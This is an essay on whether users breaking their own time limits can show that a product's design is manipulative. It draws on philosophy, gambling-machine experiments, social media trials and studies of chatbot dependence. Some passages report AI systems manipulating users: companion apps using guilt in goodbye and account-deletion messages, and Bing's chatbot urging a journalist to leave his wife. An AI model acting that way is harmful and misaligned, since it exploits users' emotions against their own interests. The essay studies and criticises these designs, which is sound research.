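Cordula may just have taken a lot of advice, so she isn't clearly a victim of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a more convincing case. Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, so Irving manipulates her into keeping her resolution. He seems to have helped her govern her own life. A defender can reply that Irving undermined her self-government that evening even though he strengthened it in the long run. Susser and colleagues would agree that he harmed her in one way, because they think even well-meant manipulation leaves people unable to understand their own motives.

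That reply may save the premise, but the case is still a problem for the test, because Irving's manipulation helps Tonya keep her resolution. Similarly, an app that lied to its users to get them to bed on time would produce few broken limits. The safer claim is that manipulation often undermines self-government, and *Autonomy and online manipulation* recommends experiments to find out when online technology does this. A claim about what often happens can support only the evidence reading.

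*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) offers good support for the premise that breaking one's own limits is a failure of self-government. Alice decides to spend some of her free evenings learning French, and she may have no deeper reason than a vague feeling that it would be a good idea. Once she has decided, governing herself means either following the decision or knowingly revoking it. One night out makes little difference, but if she keeps getting diverted, her evenings stop reflecting her decision. Like the definition of impaired control, this account requires a pattern and leaves room for a genuine change of mind.

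But a person's limit may be less authentic than the desire it restrains. Imagine a woman whose father taught her that novels are a waste of time. Every January she resolves to give them up, but by February she is happily reading them again. She arguably governs herself better when she breaks the resolution than when she makes it. Researchers could count only limits that people still endorse on calm reflection, and the question about whether they stand by the limit the next day would help identify these. But the woman might still endorse hers, because her upbringing has shaped her reflection too.

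The weakest premise is that every influence that works by undermining self-government is manipulative. In another of Graff's examples, Alice feels insecure after looking at photographs of her friends' parties when her friend Brandon happens to invite her to a concert. Her decision to go may not be rational, but Brandon has not manipulated her, because he didn't know about her mood and would have sent the same message anyway.

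The defender can answer that Brandon's message did not *work by* undermining her self-government. Pepp and colleagues, whom Graff quotes, propose that an influence is manipulation only if its tendency to undermine self-government partly explains why it occurs. By this standard, Brandon's message is not manipulation, but a feed that shows Alice a concert advertisement because insecure people tend to click on it could still be.

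The thriller remains a problem because its cliffhangers are meant to keep people reading. But they would work just as well if nobody had a bedtime, so they don't depend on readers failing to stop when they planned to. Similarly, suppose an app's goodbye message adds 1,000 hours of use a week. If 900 of those hours come from people who stay past a limit they still endorse the next day, the message depends on people failing to keep their limits. If 900 come from people who had no limit and were glad to stay, it doesn't, although it still leads some others to stay past theirs.

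The slot machine depends on people's failures, but many would still hesitate to call it manipulative, because players can read on the sign what the machine does. "Exploitative" may be a better word. At its strongest, the argument provides a good reason to think that designs wrong people when they depend on such failures. To call this wrong "manipulation", one must also claim that manipulation can be completely open, which Susser and colleagues deny.

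### The authors closest to the test

Ye argues that addictive designs should be treated as dark patterns, and gives an example from the Chinese messaging app WeChat. A user opens the app to answer a message. A red dot on another page suggests something urgent, and he follows it to his friends' posts and then to short videos. Afterwards he regrets the lost time. Drawing on the theory of Susser and colleagues, Ye says the design directed the user's attention towards an end he didn't choose. The user can see the dot, but he may not notice how it affects him.

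Two of the definitions Ye cites include something like lost control. Monge Roffarello and De Russis define attention-capturing designs as ones that exploit psychological vulnerabilities to maximize use "against the person's will". A broken limit could show that someone used a product against their will, but not that the design exploited a vulnerability. Gray and colleagues describe designs that trick people into using a system for longer than they otherwise would. Without the word "trick", this definition would cover every improvement that makes a product more worth using, so it depends mostly on trickery, which broken limits don't reveal.

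Ye also cites interviews in which Chinese students estimated that removing all persuasive designs from their phones might cut their screen time by an average of 37%. These estimates were untested, and less screen time wouldn't necessarily mean that students kept to their own limits more often. Still, the estimates suggest that many users already suspect the design of keeping them on their phones too long, even if they also blame themselves.

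*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* describes goodbye messages in which manipulation and unwanted staying are even more closely linked. But staying is the effect of these messages. To call them manipulative, we have to point to something in how they work, such as their use of guilt.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries about chatbots that influence people through months of intimate conversation. Krook compares several definitions of manipulation, including a legal one under which it means inducing someone to take a course of action they did not originally intend. That would cover the man who planned on twenty minutes and stayed for two hours, but it would also cover the woman who stayed to claim a tax refund, and anyone else who changed their plans after learning something new. Krook finds that the definitions have deception or trickery in common, which is a narrower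 idea.

Krook's examples also show that much manipulation has nothing to do with limits on use. In one, Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for the journalist Kevin Roose and encouraged him to leave his wife. If it had succeeded, he would have left her without breaking any resolution about how long to chat. Krook adds that telling people they are talking to an AI does not stop them from becoming attached to it. Labeling a chatbot as an AI may therefore not end its hidden influence, since a user can know that his companion is a machine and still have no idea how it affects him.

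### Wrongful influence without an intention

Graff thinks it is a mistake to base the case against social media algorithms on manipulation. Most accounts of manipulation require an intention or an attitude, and Graff cannot find a suitable person or thing to attribute it to. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own, and its carefully controlled public statements are poor evidence of them. Each employee may have failed to foresee an effect that the company as a whole could have foreseen. Few people would base the case on the intentions of an algorithm.

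Graff instead proposes that an influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. A company that exposes people to asbestos has wronged them whether or not it meant to, and nobody has to prove which of them will fall ill. Graff stays neutral on whether to call the wrong "manipulation".

The impaired-control measure may fit this proposal better than it fits any account of manipulation. Graff offers examples of how feeds could divert people from their commitments, but leaves a fuller review of the evidence to later work. An experiment could estimate one part of the risk, without requiring evidence of bad intent, by comparing how often users of two designs break limits they still endorse.

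The risk view seems too broad, because it also covers the thriller writer, who predictably puts readers' bedtimes at risk and could avoid this by writing duller chapters. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees and that only a high probability of a substantial loss matters. Graff also argues that algorithms are especially dangerous because they can detect and exploit a user's passing moods. This seems right, but the measure doesn't show how many broken limits amount to a substantial loss, so someone still has to decide.

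Graff may also give up on intention too early. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks that manipulation requires only aiming to get people to do what one wants and being reckless about the means. A product team that wants longer sessions has that aim. The team may not know at first that a new goodbye message makes people break their limits, but if it later sees this effect in an experiment and keeps the message, it can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen it. Measuring impaired control can therefore help establish recklessness, as long as the people who could change the design see the results.

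### What the user would accept

In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Aylsworth accepts that advertising often manipulates people and asks when this is wrong. Aylsworth's answer draws on John Christman's account of autonomy. On that account, a desire is a person's own if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to that process, provided that nothing prevented them from reflecting properly and their reflection was minimally rational and free of self-deception.

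Two invented users show the difference. Maya's social media feed plays on her unconscious fears, and she buys things she doesn't need. Ricardo has told a news site that he wants to read a wider range of opinions. The site gets him to do so by hinting that well-read people are attractive, which plays on his unconscious desire for sex appeal. Both have been manipulated, but Maya would reject the process if she understood it, and Ricardo might not. Aylsworth also says he would consent to the sort of manipulation used by exercise and language apps that notify users about their streak of daily activity, because it promotes a goal he has set for himself.

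Whether people accept an influence doesn't always match whether they break their own limits. Maya has set no limit on her shopping, so she breaks none, but Aylsworth thinks the site has wronged her. A student of Spanish might stay up past her bedtime most nights to protect her streak on a language app, and be grateful for the push. She has impaired control over her bedtime, yet by Aylsworth's standard the app may have done nothing wrong.

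A researcher could also put Aylsworth's question to the man with the companion app, by explaining how the company selected the goodbye message and asking whether he accepts being influenced that way. During a session, his answer may be as unreliable as the Swedish gamblers' sense of control. Months with a companion may also have changed what he is willing to accept. Aylsworth discusses a similar worry about advertising, that it can persuade people to adopt a whole way of life and to approve of the desires it creates in them. Asking new users before they become attached would reduce this problem, but they would have to imagine an influence they had not yet felt.

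Aylsworth expects most manipulative advertising to fail this standard, because people don't usually want others to plant desires in them for profit. That may be too hasty, since a bakery that lets the smell of bread drift into the street does it for profit, and few of its customers would object if they found out. Users might also accept some goodbye messages and resent others. Asking them about each message, as well as counting the limits it breaks, would help distinguish a push they welcome from one they would refuse.

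## From a user's loss of control to a fault in the design

A control questionnaire scores a user, but an allegation of manipulation is against a product or its maker. A user could score badly because of the app, problems they had before installing it, or both, and the score alone doesn't show which.

Surveying many users doesn't solve the problem. Lopez-Gonzalez, Granero and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived Impact of Gambling Advertising can Predict Gambling Severity*, asked 210 patients with gambling disorder how much gambling advertisements affected them. Those who felt more affected tended to have more severe problems. The advertisements may have made their gambling worse, but people who already gamble heavily may also pay more attention to advertisements.

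### Differences between gamblers

The pathways model is an influential account of how people come to have gambling problems for different reasons. Blaszczynski (2000), in *Pathways to Pathological Gambling*, described an early version, which he later developed with Lia Nower. It has three groups:

- **"Normal" problem gamblers** had no psychological disorder beforehand. They gamble too much because of poor judgment, and any depression or anxiety follows from their losses.
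- **Emotionally vulnerable gamblers** were already anxious, depressed or short of ways to cope, and they gamble to escape.
- **Impulsive gamblers** have a biological tendency to act rashly, which also shows in other parts of their lives, such as drinking or crime.

Blaszczynski noticed that depression had impaired some patients' control over gambling, while gambling had made others depressed. Both groups scored similarly on depression tests. A chatbot study that found depression alongside broken limits would likewise not show which had caused the other.

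The evidence for the three groups was thin in 2000. Blaszczynski relied on clinical experience and on follow-up studies in which some treated gamblers returned to controlled gambling, some abstained and others kept gambling uncontrollably. He looked for pre-treatment differences in personality or background among these patients and found none. He suggested that the effects of gambling had hidden the differences, which is possible but hard to check afterwards.

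A product can be at fault even if the user had earlier troubles, because a design can do most of its damage to people who were already vulnerable. Suppose 10% of both calm and impulsive players exceed their budgets on a slow slot machine. On a fast one, 12% of the calm players and 40% of the impulsive players do. The extra failures among the impulsive players required both speed and impulsiveness, so we can't attribute them to just one. But we can estimate how many fewer would fail on a slower machine.

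### Differences between machines

In *Manipulations of the Features of Standard Video Lottery Terminal (VLT) Games* (2001), Loba and colleagues tested how changes to gambling machines affect players. They had 60 regular players try games at different speeds, with and without sound. When a game with spinning reels was fast and had sound, pathological gamblers reported more difficulty stopping than the other players did. The invented example has the same kind of combined effect, but the players in this study were rating their difficulty, not trying to keep to a limit.

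In *Structural Changes to Electronic Gaming Machines as Effective Harm Minimization Strategies*, Sharpe and colleagues (2005) tested machines with slower reels, a lower maximum bet or a restriction on large banknotes with 779 players in clubs and hotels. They concluded that only the lower maximum bet was likely to reduce harm. People played the machines with that limit for less time and lost less money.

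A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. In *Near Wins Prolong Gambling on a Video Lottery Terminal* (2003), Côté and colleagues found that people who saw near misses played 33% more games than people who saw none. But in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (2020), Pisklak and colleagues found no such effect in experiments with pigeons and people. The effect may therefore depend on details of the game, or be weaker than the first result suggests.

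A loss disguised as a win happens when a player bets on many lines at once and gets back less than the total bet, but the machine still plays its winning sounds. Someone who bets 100 credits and gets 30 back has lost 70. In *Losses Disguised as Wins in Modern Multi-Line Video Slot Machines* (2010), Dixon and colleagues found that players sweated after these losses much as they did after real wins. This suggests that the sounds mislead people, which matters for accounts that tie manipulation to deception, but the study doesn't show that anyone gambled for longer than they wanted.

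These experiments establish that design can change how people gamble, but for the impaired-control test they would also have to count broken limits.

### Comparing two versions of a product

The test needs to compare people who get a feature with similar people who don't. Researchers first record the limits that users want to keep, and then let chance decide who gets which version:

effect of the feature = failure rate with it on − failure rate with it off

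The failure rate is the share of all users assigned to a version who repeatedly break their own limits. Users are assigned at random so that lonely people and insomniacs will be about equally common in both groups.

Here is an invented example. A companion app asks 2,000 users how long they want to spend on it each evening. It then gives 1,000 of them emotional goodbye messages and the other 1,000 a plain "goodbye". A user counts as failing if he breaks his limit on at least three evenings in a month. With the emotional messages 340 users fail (34%), and without them 280 fail (28%). The difference is 6 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

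√(0.34 × 0.66 / 1,000 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 2 to 10 points. With only 100 users per version and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −7 to 19 points, and the company could not tell whether the messages did any harm.

Most of the users who failed would probably have failed without the messages. If the messages never help anyone keep a limit, they caused 60 of the 340 failures, or about 18%. The experiment can therefore provide good evidence against the messages without showing that they caused any particular man's late nights.

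### When to ask for the limit

Asking users for their limits after assigning them to groups would bias the result, because the feature can change their answers. Suppose the company waits a week before asking, and by then 100 of the 340 users who would have failed with the emotional messages have noticed that they always stay for an hour. They give an hour as their limit and keep to it. The failure rate in the group receiving the messages falls to 24%, below the 28% in the other group. The messages then appear to improve users' self-control, when they have only led some users to expect less of themselves.

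Asking beforehand has a drawback too, since it can change behaviour. Medical Xpress' *Want to spend less time online?* (2021) describes experiments by Jordan Etkin, Shalena Srna and Jackie Silverman in which people with optional time limits spent more time online than people without them. If both groups state a limit, the comparison is still fair, but the result may not apply to ordinary users, who are never asked. Researchers could check this by adding two groups that nobody asks for a limit, one with the feature and one without. If the feature adds twenty minutes a day for those users but only five for users who stated a limit, the main experiment probably underestimates its effect on ordinary users.

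### What the average can hide

A difference of 6 points could mean that the messages cause 60 users in every 1,000 to fail and help nobody. It could also mean that they cause 160 to fail and help another 100 keep a limit they would otherwise have broken, perhaps because a goodbye message reminds them of the time. The experiment measures only the net effect, since nobody can use both versions in the same month. Based on the failure rates alone, the messages could be causing anywhere from 6% to 34% of users to fail.

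The harm may also fall mostly on a small group. Suppose 100 of the users in each group were severely lonely when the experiment began:

| | Fail with emotional messages | Fail with plain goodbye | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Severely lonely (100 per version) | 80 | 30 | 50 points |
| Everyone else (900 per version) | 260 | 250 | about 1 point |
| All users (1,000 per version) | 340 | 280 | 6 points |

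The messages would then be nearly harmless for most people but very bad for the loneliest tenth. Researchers should measure loneliness before assigning versions and say in advance that they will compare users at different levels of loneliness. If they try fifty ways of dividing the users afterwards, some will show large differences by chance.

Average time spent has the same problem. An average increase of six minutes a day could mean five extra hours a day for one user in fifty and no change for anyone else.

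### How much social media use comes from self-control problems?

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports the most informative experiment on self-control and social media. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. An app recorded how long participants used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones, which averaged 153 minutes a day at the start. The researchers then randomly offered some participants a payment for using these apps less, and independently offered some participants a tool for setting limits.

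For three weeks, participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of the apps. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less than participants without the offer, a reduction of 39%. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. This suggests that social media use is partly a habit that weakens when people cut back.

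Participants with the tool could set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the next day. When they reached a limit, the app closed. Some could extend the limit at once, some had to wait for up to 20 minutes, and some could not extend it at all. Using the tool was optional, but at the end 78% still had limits strict enough to have restricted their earlier use. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. Their willingness to pay for restrictions suggests that they did not expect to keep to their limits unaided.

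The limits, if kept, would have cut participants' use across all apps by 53 minutes a day from its earlier level. The actual reduction was smaller, mainly because people extended their limits when they reached them. An extension is the closest thing in the experiment to a broken limit, although some people surely had good reasons to extend, such as finishing a conversation with a friend.

**Predicted use.** Allcott and colleagues also asked participants to predict their app use in the coming weeks, and offered a financial reward for accuracy. Participants who had neither the payment nor the limits underestimated their use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. More than half of all participants thought they used their phones too much, and on average these people wanted to cut their use by 34%. Many people apparently expect to use their phones more than they would like. Asking the man with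 the companion app how long he will stay could therefore miss most of his problem, because he may correctly predict two hours but wish it were twenty minutes.

**The share due to self-control problems.** Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems, people would use these apps 31% less. They start from the effect of the limits in the first three weeks, about 24 minutes a day, and assume that the limits removed all temptation. They then allow for habit. In their model, each minute of daily use that people give up weakens the habit enough to remove about another 0.49 minutes, which in turn weakens it further:

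24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day, or 31% of 153

The experiment measured only the first 24 minutes, and the rest is a prediction. Allcott and colleagues point out that if habits weaken as predicted, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks, but it shrank slightly. They suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits. On the other hand, most of their alternative assumptions give estimates above 31%, because the limits probably did not remove all temptation.

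The 31% is also an average. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The experiment's main limitation for the impaired-control test is that everyone used the same social media apps. It varied payments and limits but not infinite scroll or autoplay, so the 31% does not measure the share of use that the apps' design causes. A similar experiment might find that people eat more biscuits than they planned, but that would not show that the baker did anything wrong.

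### Newer studies

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) comes closer to testing a design. It randomly divided 269 teenagers into three groups, each with a different interruption when they opened a social media app. One group had to wait six seconds. Another had to say how long they planned to stay, and got a reminder if they went over. The third only had to reflect on why they were opening the app, and only every fifth time. Over four weeks, use fell by 36% in the group that had to wait and 31% in the group that had to set a time, but barely changed in the group that had to reflect.

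The wait effectively removes a feature, instant access. It led to 59% fewer sessions, but the average session became 40% longer. This fits the distinction between starting and continuing, because a pause at the start lets people reconsider opening the app but doesn't help them leave. The wait may also have discouraged mainly short visits, which would raise the average even if nobody stayed longer.

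None of the groups of teenagers reported a change in how much control they felt they had. They may have used social media less without controlling their use any better, or the questionnaire may have missed a real improvement. Counting how often they exceeded their planned time would help decide between these explanations, but only one group stated a plan each time.

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) tested a more typical feature, personalized recommendations. It paid some users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to switch them off for four weeks, and others to stop using the app altogether. Afterwards, the first group used Douyin less than a control group did, while the second group showed no significant change. This suggests that recommendations affect how much people use the app, but people may use it less because its videos have become less interesting.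 Showing whether they also gained control would require comparing their use with the limits they set for themselves.

Zheng and Choe (2026), in *To Stop or Not to Stop*, instead measured intentions during use. Up to sixteen times a day, their app asked 37 people to rate, from 1 to 10, whether they should stop using their phone or continue, and then recorded how much longer they used it. This method would detect someone who wants to stop and doesn't, but it would miss the man with the companion app if his judgment has shifted by half past ten, because he would sincerely answer "continue".

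Purchases can also show what people intended. Bao (2026), in *Just One More Clip*, studied 11,512 American viewers of a drama with 80 one-minute episodes, most of which they had to pay for. A $4.99 package covered about eight episodes, at 62 cents each, while a $29.99 package covered about 82, at 37 cents each. Someone who repeatedly buys the small package pays more per episode than someone who buys the large one, which suggests that they kept intending to stop soon.

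A viewer might also buy a small package to find out whether the drama is any good. Bao tested this by calculating what viewers would have saved if everyone had bought a $9.99 package instead of their first $4.99 one at a given stage. On average, they would have lost money at most stages and saved $0.20 to $2.62 only between episodes 40 and 70. Bao considers this strong evidence of self-control problems, but it seems more modest because it depends on about 250 purchases by people who were already halfway through.

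Bao's model predicts that if the platform stopped selling the $4.99 package, viewers would be better off by $0.46 each and the platform's profit would fall from $5.32 to $4.01 per user. The platform could test this prediction about its design by withdrawing the package for a random half of its users.

### Where to set the threshold

Statistical significance is a poor threshold because it depends so much on the number of users. With a million users per version, a difference of 0.2 percentage points would be statistically significant. Most people would hesitate to call a design manipulative for that, though in an app with 50 million users it would mean 100,000 more people failing to keep their limits.

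A minimum effect would be better, but any particular number is partly arbitrary. Suppose a regulator chose 5 points. The best estimate for the invented goodbye messages is 6, but the interval also includes effects as small as 2. The regulator would have to decide whether the estimate is enough or the whole interval must lie above 5. A low threshold makes sense for deciding which designs to investigate, and a much higher one for accusing a company, because a false accusation does more harm than an unnecessary investigation.

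The test should also consider more than the size of the effect. Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features from merely engaging ones by asking whether users would want them if they chose in advance. A better search function and an emotional goodbye message might each make 3% more users break their limits. If nine users in ten would choose the search function and only one in ten the message, it would be unreasonable to treat the two alike. A separate limit for vulnerable groups would also help, since the messages in the table stay well under a 10-point threshold across all users but add 50 points for the loneliest.

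Testing one feature at a time can make a whole product look better than it is. If an app has both autoplay and infinite scroll, switching off either may change little because the other still keeps people watching. Researchers should also compare the full product with a version that has neither.

Finding the threshold that best separates manipulative designs from innocent ones would require a set of designs independently rated for manipulation. The same ratings are needed to treat impaired control as evidence of manipulation at all. Without them, any threshold is a policy choice about how much loss of control to tolerate.

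### How a company could lower its score

A company could reduce the number of broken limits by getting fewer people to set limits, as the app that hid its clock did. Allcott and colleagues note that most major platforms and devices have tools for setting limits, but people rarely use them, partly because the tools are buried in menus. In their experiment, which made limits easy to find and guided people through setting them, 89% set a limit strict enough to matter at some point.

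A company could also encourage generous limits. Techno Sapiens' *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes an experiment with a five-minute online task in which researchers randomly assigned some people to choose a limit of three to four minutes and others to choose 10 to 40 seconds. People with the low limits spent less time than people with no limit, but in earlier experiments limits generally increased the time people spent. An app that suggests "three hours" to a user who wanted thirty minutes might therefore get him to use it more and break fewer limits.

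An app can also exploit how a limit is defined. If tapping "fifteen more minutes" counts as setting a new limit, a user who taps it hasn't broken the old one. If the limit applies to each session, the app can let a user leave on time and send him a notification ten minutes later, and any time he then spends counts toward a new session.

Much of this becomes harder if someone other than the company asks users to set a daily limit before they are randomly assigned a version. Users should answer in their own words, without a suggested number. The count should include every user, even those who set no limit, and the original limit should stand unless the user changes it and still endorses the change the next day. The researchers should also publish each group's average limit and total time spent. If users break fewer limits while the average limit and total time both rise, the company has probably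 taught them to expect less of themselves.

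## Evidence on chatbots and AI companions

Researchers have surveyed chatbot users, read their posts and run large experiments with them, but have rarely asked what limits users set for themselves. Most of the evidence therefore covers things related to impaired control, such as attachment, mood or time spent.

### What the questionnaires measure

The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has eleven statements, which people rate from 1 ("disagree") to 5 ("agree"). Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) print the version they used in a trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. One statement, that the person has tried and failed to use the chatbot less, describes impaired control. Another is about opening the chatbot unintentionally, which could be a sign of impaired control or a harmless habit. The other nine cover topics such as lost sleep, procrastination and lying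 about one's use.

A person's score is the average of all eleven ratings. Someone who fully agrees that they have failed to cut down, and fully disagrees with everything else, scores close to the minimum:

(5 + 10 × 1) / 11 ≈ 1.36

Someone who has never tried to cut down but fully agrees with the other ten statements scores 4.64. An average score therefore can't show whether anyone broke a limit.

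Fang and colleagues also measured emotional dependence, using five statements adapted from a scale about dependence on other people. One is that the person always needs the chatbot to be available, and another is that they could not bear to lose access to it. None of the five is about keeping to limits on use, so the man with the companion app could disagree with all of them and still use it for two hours every night.

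Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that researchers use the same words for three different things. Some mean compulsive use, which they usually model on behavioural addiction. Others mean relying on AI for tasks people could do themselves, and others mean emotional dependence. Eight of the studies didn't define the problem.

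Reliance on a chatbot, emotional attachment to it and compulsive use can easily occur separately. A student may hand every essay to ChatGPT and see no reason to stop. A widower may be heartbroken if his companion app shuts down, yet never talk to it for longer than he planned. Only compulsive use is close to impaired control, and a questionnaire on compulsive use may not measure whether people exceed their own limits.

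Many of the questionnaires mix the three. One that Dagnino and colleagues examined includes finding it difficult to stop using ChatGPT, regarding ChatGPT as an intimate friend, and always preferring it for finding information. The last may just mean that ChatGPT is useful. Another questionnaire has a "functional dependence" score that mostly reflects trust in what the AI writes. The scale of Dependence on AI covers feelings of vulnerability, worries about relevance and performance, keeping up an image, seeking approval and fear of becoming obsolete. None of these five is about limiting one's use, but researchers used the scale in five of the other studies, including some about compulsive use.

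Several teams made their scales by rewording addiction questionnaires about social media, smartphones, computers and, in one case, fast food. Like the questionnaire about addiction to offline friends, a scale made this way can produce stable scores whether or not the addiction exists.

The confusion also makes it hard to combine results. Dagnino and colleagues regrouped the studies by what their questions measured. Compulsive use was associated with depression, loneliness and low self-esteem, while reliance on AI for tasks was associated with academic stress and trust in AI. A finding that stressed students depend on AI is therefore not evidence that stress makes people lose control over their use. Nearly all the studies were surveys, mostly conducted at a single point in time, and more than half sampled college or university students.

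### Is there a chatbot addiction?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that researchers have no good grounds for speaking of "ChatGPT addiction". They count at least four scales already developed for it, all based on the criteria for substance use disorders. They would call a behaviour addictive only with convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and they find none for chatbots. They also warn that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and to excessive regulation of useful tools.

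Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* that chatbot addiction is real. They agree that researchers shouldn't treat everyday behaviour as a disease, but think leaving real problems undiagnosed is also harmful. Their main argument is that people who describe themselves as addicted to chatbots report the same symptoms as people with other addictions, including conflict with daily life and failed attempts to cut down.

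They also suggest that chatbots are so attractive because users can get exactly what they want, on any subject, with almost no effort. They call this the "AI Genie" phenomenon. A chatbot can continue any story in any direction when the user types a request, whereas a television series ends and a friend gets tired or disagrees.

This is a plausible account of why people might find chatbots hard to stop using, but it would also explain why people enjoy them. The evidence about symptoms is also weaker than it looks. Shen and colleagues took most of their list of symptoms from Griffiths' six components and kept only posts by people who already described their use as addictive, so some of the components were almost bound to appear. In the Instagram surveys, many more people called themselves addicted than had symptoms of addiction.

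Still, the posts contain first-hand reports of impaired control and damage to people's lives, which is some of the evidence that Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues asked for. They show that some people have serious trouble with chatbots, but not how many do or whether addiction explains the trouble better than loneliness or depression.

### Users' own accounts

Shen and colleagues searched 14 Reddit communities for posts and comments written between the release of ChatGPT and April 2025. They collected 794 and kept the 334 in which people described their own addictive use. Three coders then sorted the accounts by type of use, symptoms, and what seemed to have drawn people in.

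They found three types. In Escapist Roleplay (125 cases), people become absorbed in stories and characters that they create with the chatbot. In Pseudosocial Companion (86 cases), people treat the chatbot as a partner, friend or therapist. In Epistemic Rabbit Hole (13 cases), people keep asking it questions. The type was unclear in the remaining accounts.

Of the 334 accounts, 197 mentioned symptoms. The most common was salience, in which the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts or behaviour. It appeared in 109 accounts. Conflict with other parts of life appeared in 63, and relapse, which Shen and colleagues define as being unable to cut down voluntarily, appeared in 45. Relapse was about equally common among people who role-played (23%) and people with companions (22%).

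The 45 accounts of relapse are the most direct evidence that chatbot users fail to keep their own limits. One user repeatedly deleted and reinstalled the app. Two others dreamed about using a chatbot while trying to cut back, and one of them woke up believing they had broken a streak of days without AI.

But the share of addicted users who fail to cut down could be higher or lower than 23% (45 out of 197). Nobody asked these people whether they had tried to cut down, so someone who didn't mention a failed attempt may have had several. On the other hand, people who cut down easily have little reason to write about it, and the researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction" and "hooked".

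The accounts also suggest causes other than the product. Twenty-two accounts mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, fantasizing so much that it interferes with daily life. One user had struggled with it for a long time and thought Character.AI had made it far worse. That may be right, but a post can't show how much the user would have daydreamed without the app.

Some design features look suspicious. According to Shen and colleagues, Character.AI warns users who try to delete their accounts that they will lose "the love that we shared", along with their chats and memories. Users see this message just as they act on a decision to leave for good. The company could easily test its effect by showing half of them a plain confirmation instead and comparing how many in each group still have an account a month later.

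*Frictionless Love* covers far more posts, 248,830 from seven Reddit communities, from which the researchers extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions. They identified ten companion roles, such as soulmate, coach and guardian, and inferred signs of addiction from the harms people described. Romantic partners were often associated with using the companion to change one's mood (38%) and with strong attachment (15%). Coaches (25%) and guardians (19%) were more often associated with disruption to daily life, which suggests that non-romantic companions can also cause problems.

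The researchers started from Griffiths' six components but renamed them. Relapse became "inability to quit chatbot", which is close to failed control. Tolerance became "attachment to chatbot", though they still described it as escalating use. Someone can be attached to a companion without needing more of it over time, so a high rate of "attachment" is hard to interpret.

The choice of posts may also exaggerate the problems. From the largest community they used, the researchers took only posts whose upvotes exceeded their downvotes by more than 25. A dramatic account of a failed attempt to quit probably gets more upvotes than a report of an uneventful week.

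### The MIT and OpenAI trial

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning people to different chatbots. Fang and colleagues, at MIT and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly gave participants a text version, a neutral voice version or a warmer, more expressive voice version. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled.

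Participants with the expressive voice used ChatGPT the most, averaging 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. But after adjusting for time spent, both voice groups scored slightly lower than the text group on emotional dependence and problematic use. The differences in problematic use were 0.03 and 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Because the score is an average across eleven statements, a difference of 0.04 is equivalent to less than half a point on one statement.

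Adjusting for usage time also makes the comparison harder to interpret. If an expressive voice makes people use the chatbot more, and more use increases dependence, holding time constant leaves part of the voice's harm out of the estimate. A company deciding whether to offer the voice would want to know its total effect.

People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month and scored higher for dependence and problematic use, even allowing for their scores at the start. But nobody assigned them to heavy use, so something that happened during the month, such as a breakup, could have made them both lonelier and more eager to talk.

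The trial did not measure whether people kept their own limits, apart from that one statement about failing to cut down. Its rules also made a limit difficult to set, because participants had agreed to use the chatbot every day and the researchers excluded anyone who missed the task three days running. The results would have left out a participant who decided to take a week off and did so. The trial is much better evidence about how people feel after a month of short daily chats than about whether they can stop.

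### Wanting an AI more while liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether how much people want to use a chatbot can diverge from how much they like it, as some addiction researchers think happens with drugs. The study used a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make a chatbot warmer or colder. The warm versions joked, showed emotion and claimed to have had experiences, while the cold ones were formal and distant.

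In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation they rated how likeable and engaging it was, from 0 to 100. At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and liked the cold ones more than they had at first.

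To measure wanting, Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week. People who used warm versions of the AI scored 6 points higher on average than people who used cold ones, and the gap grew over the month. The people who used warm versions also became more interested in having an AI companion in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

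Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by how their own ratings changed and found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a signal of dependency. Talking to a warm version instead of a cold one produced about one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 among those who also discussed personal matters.

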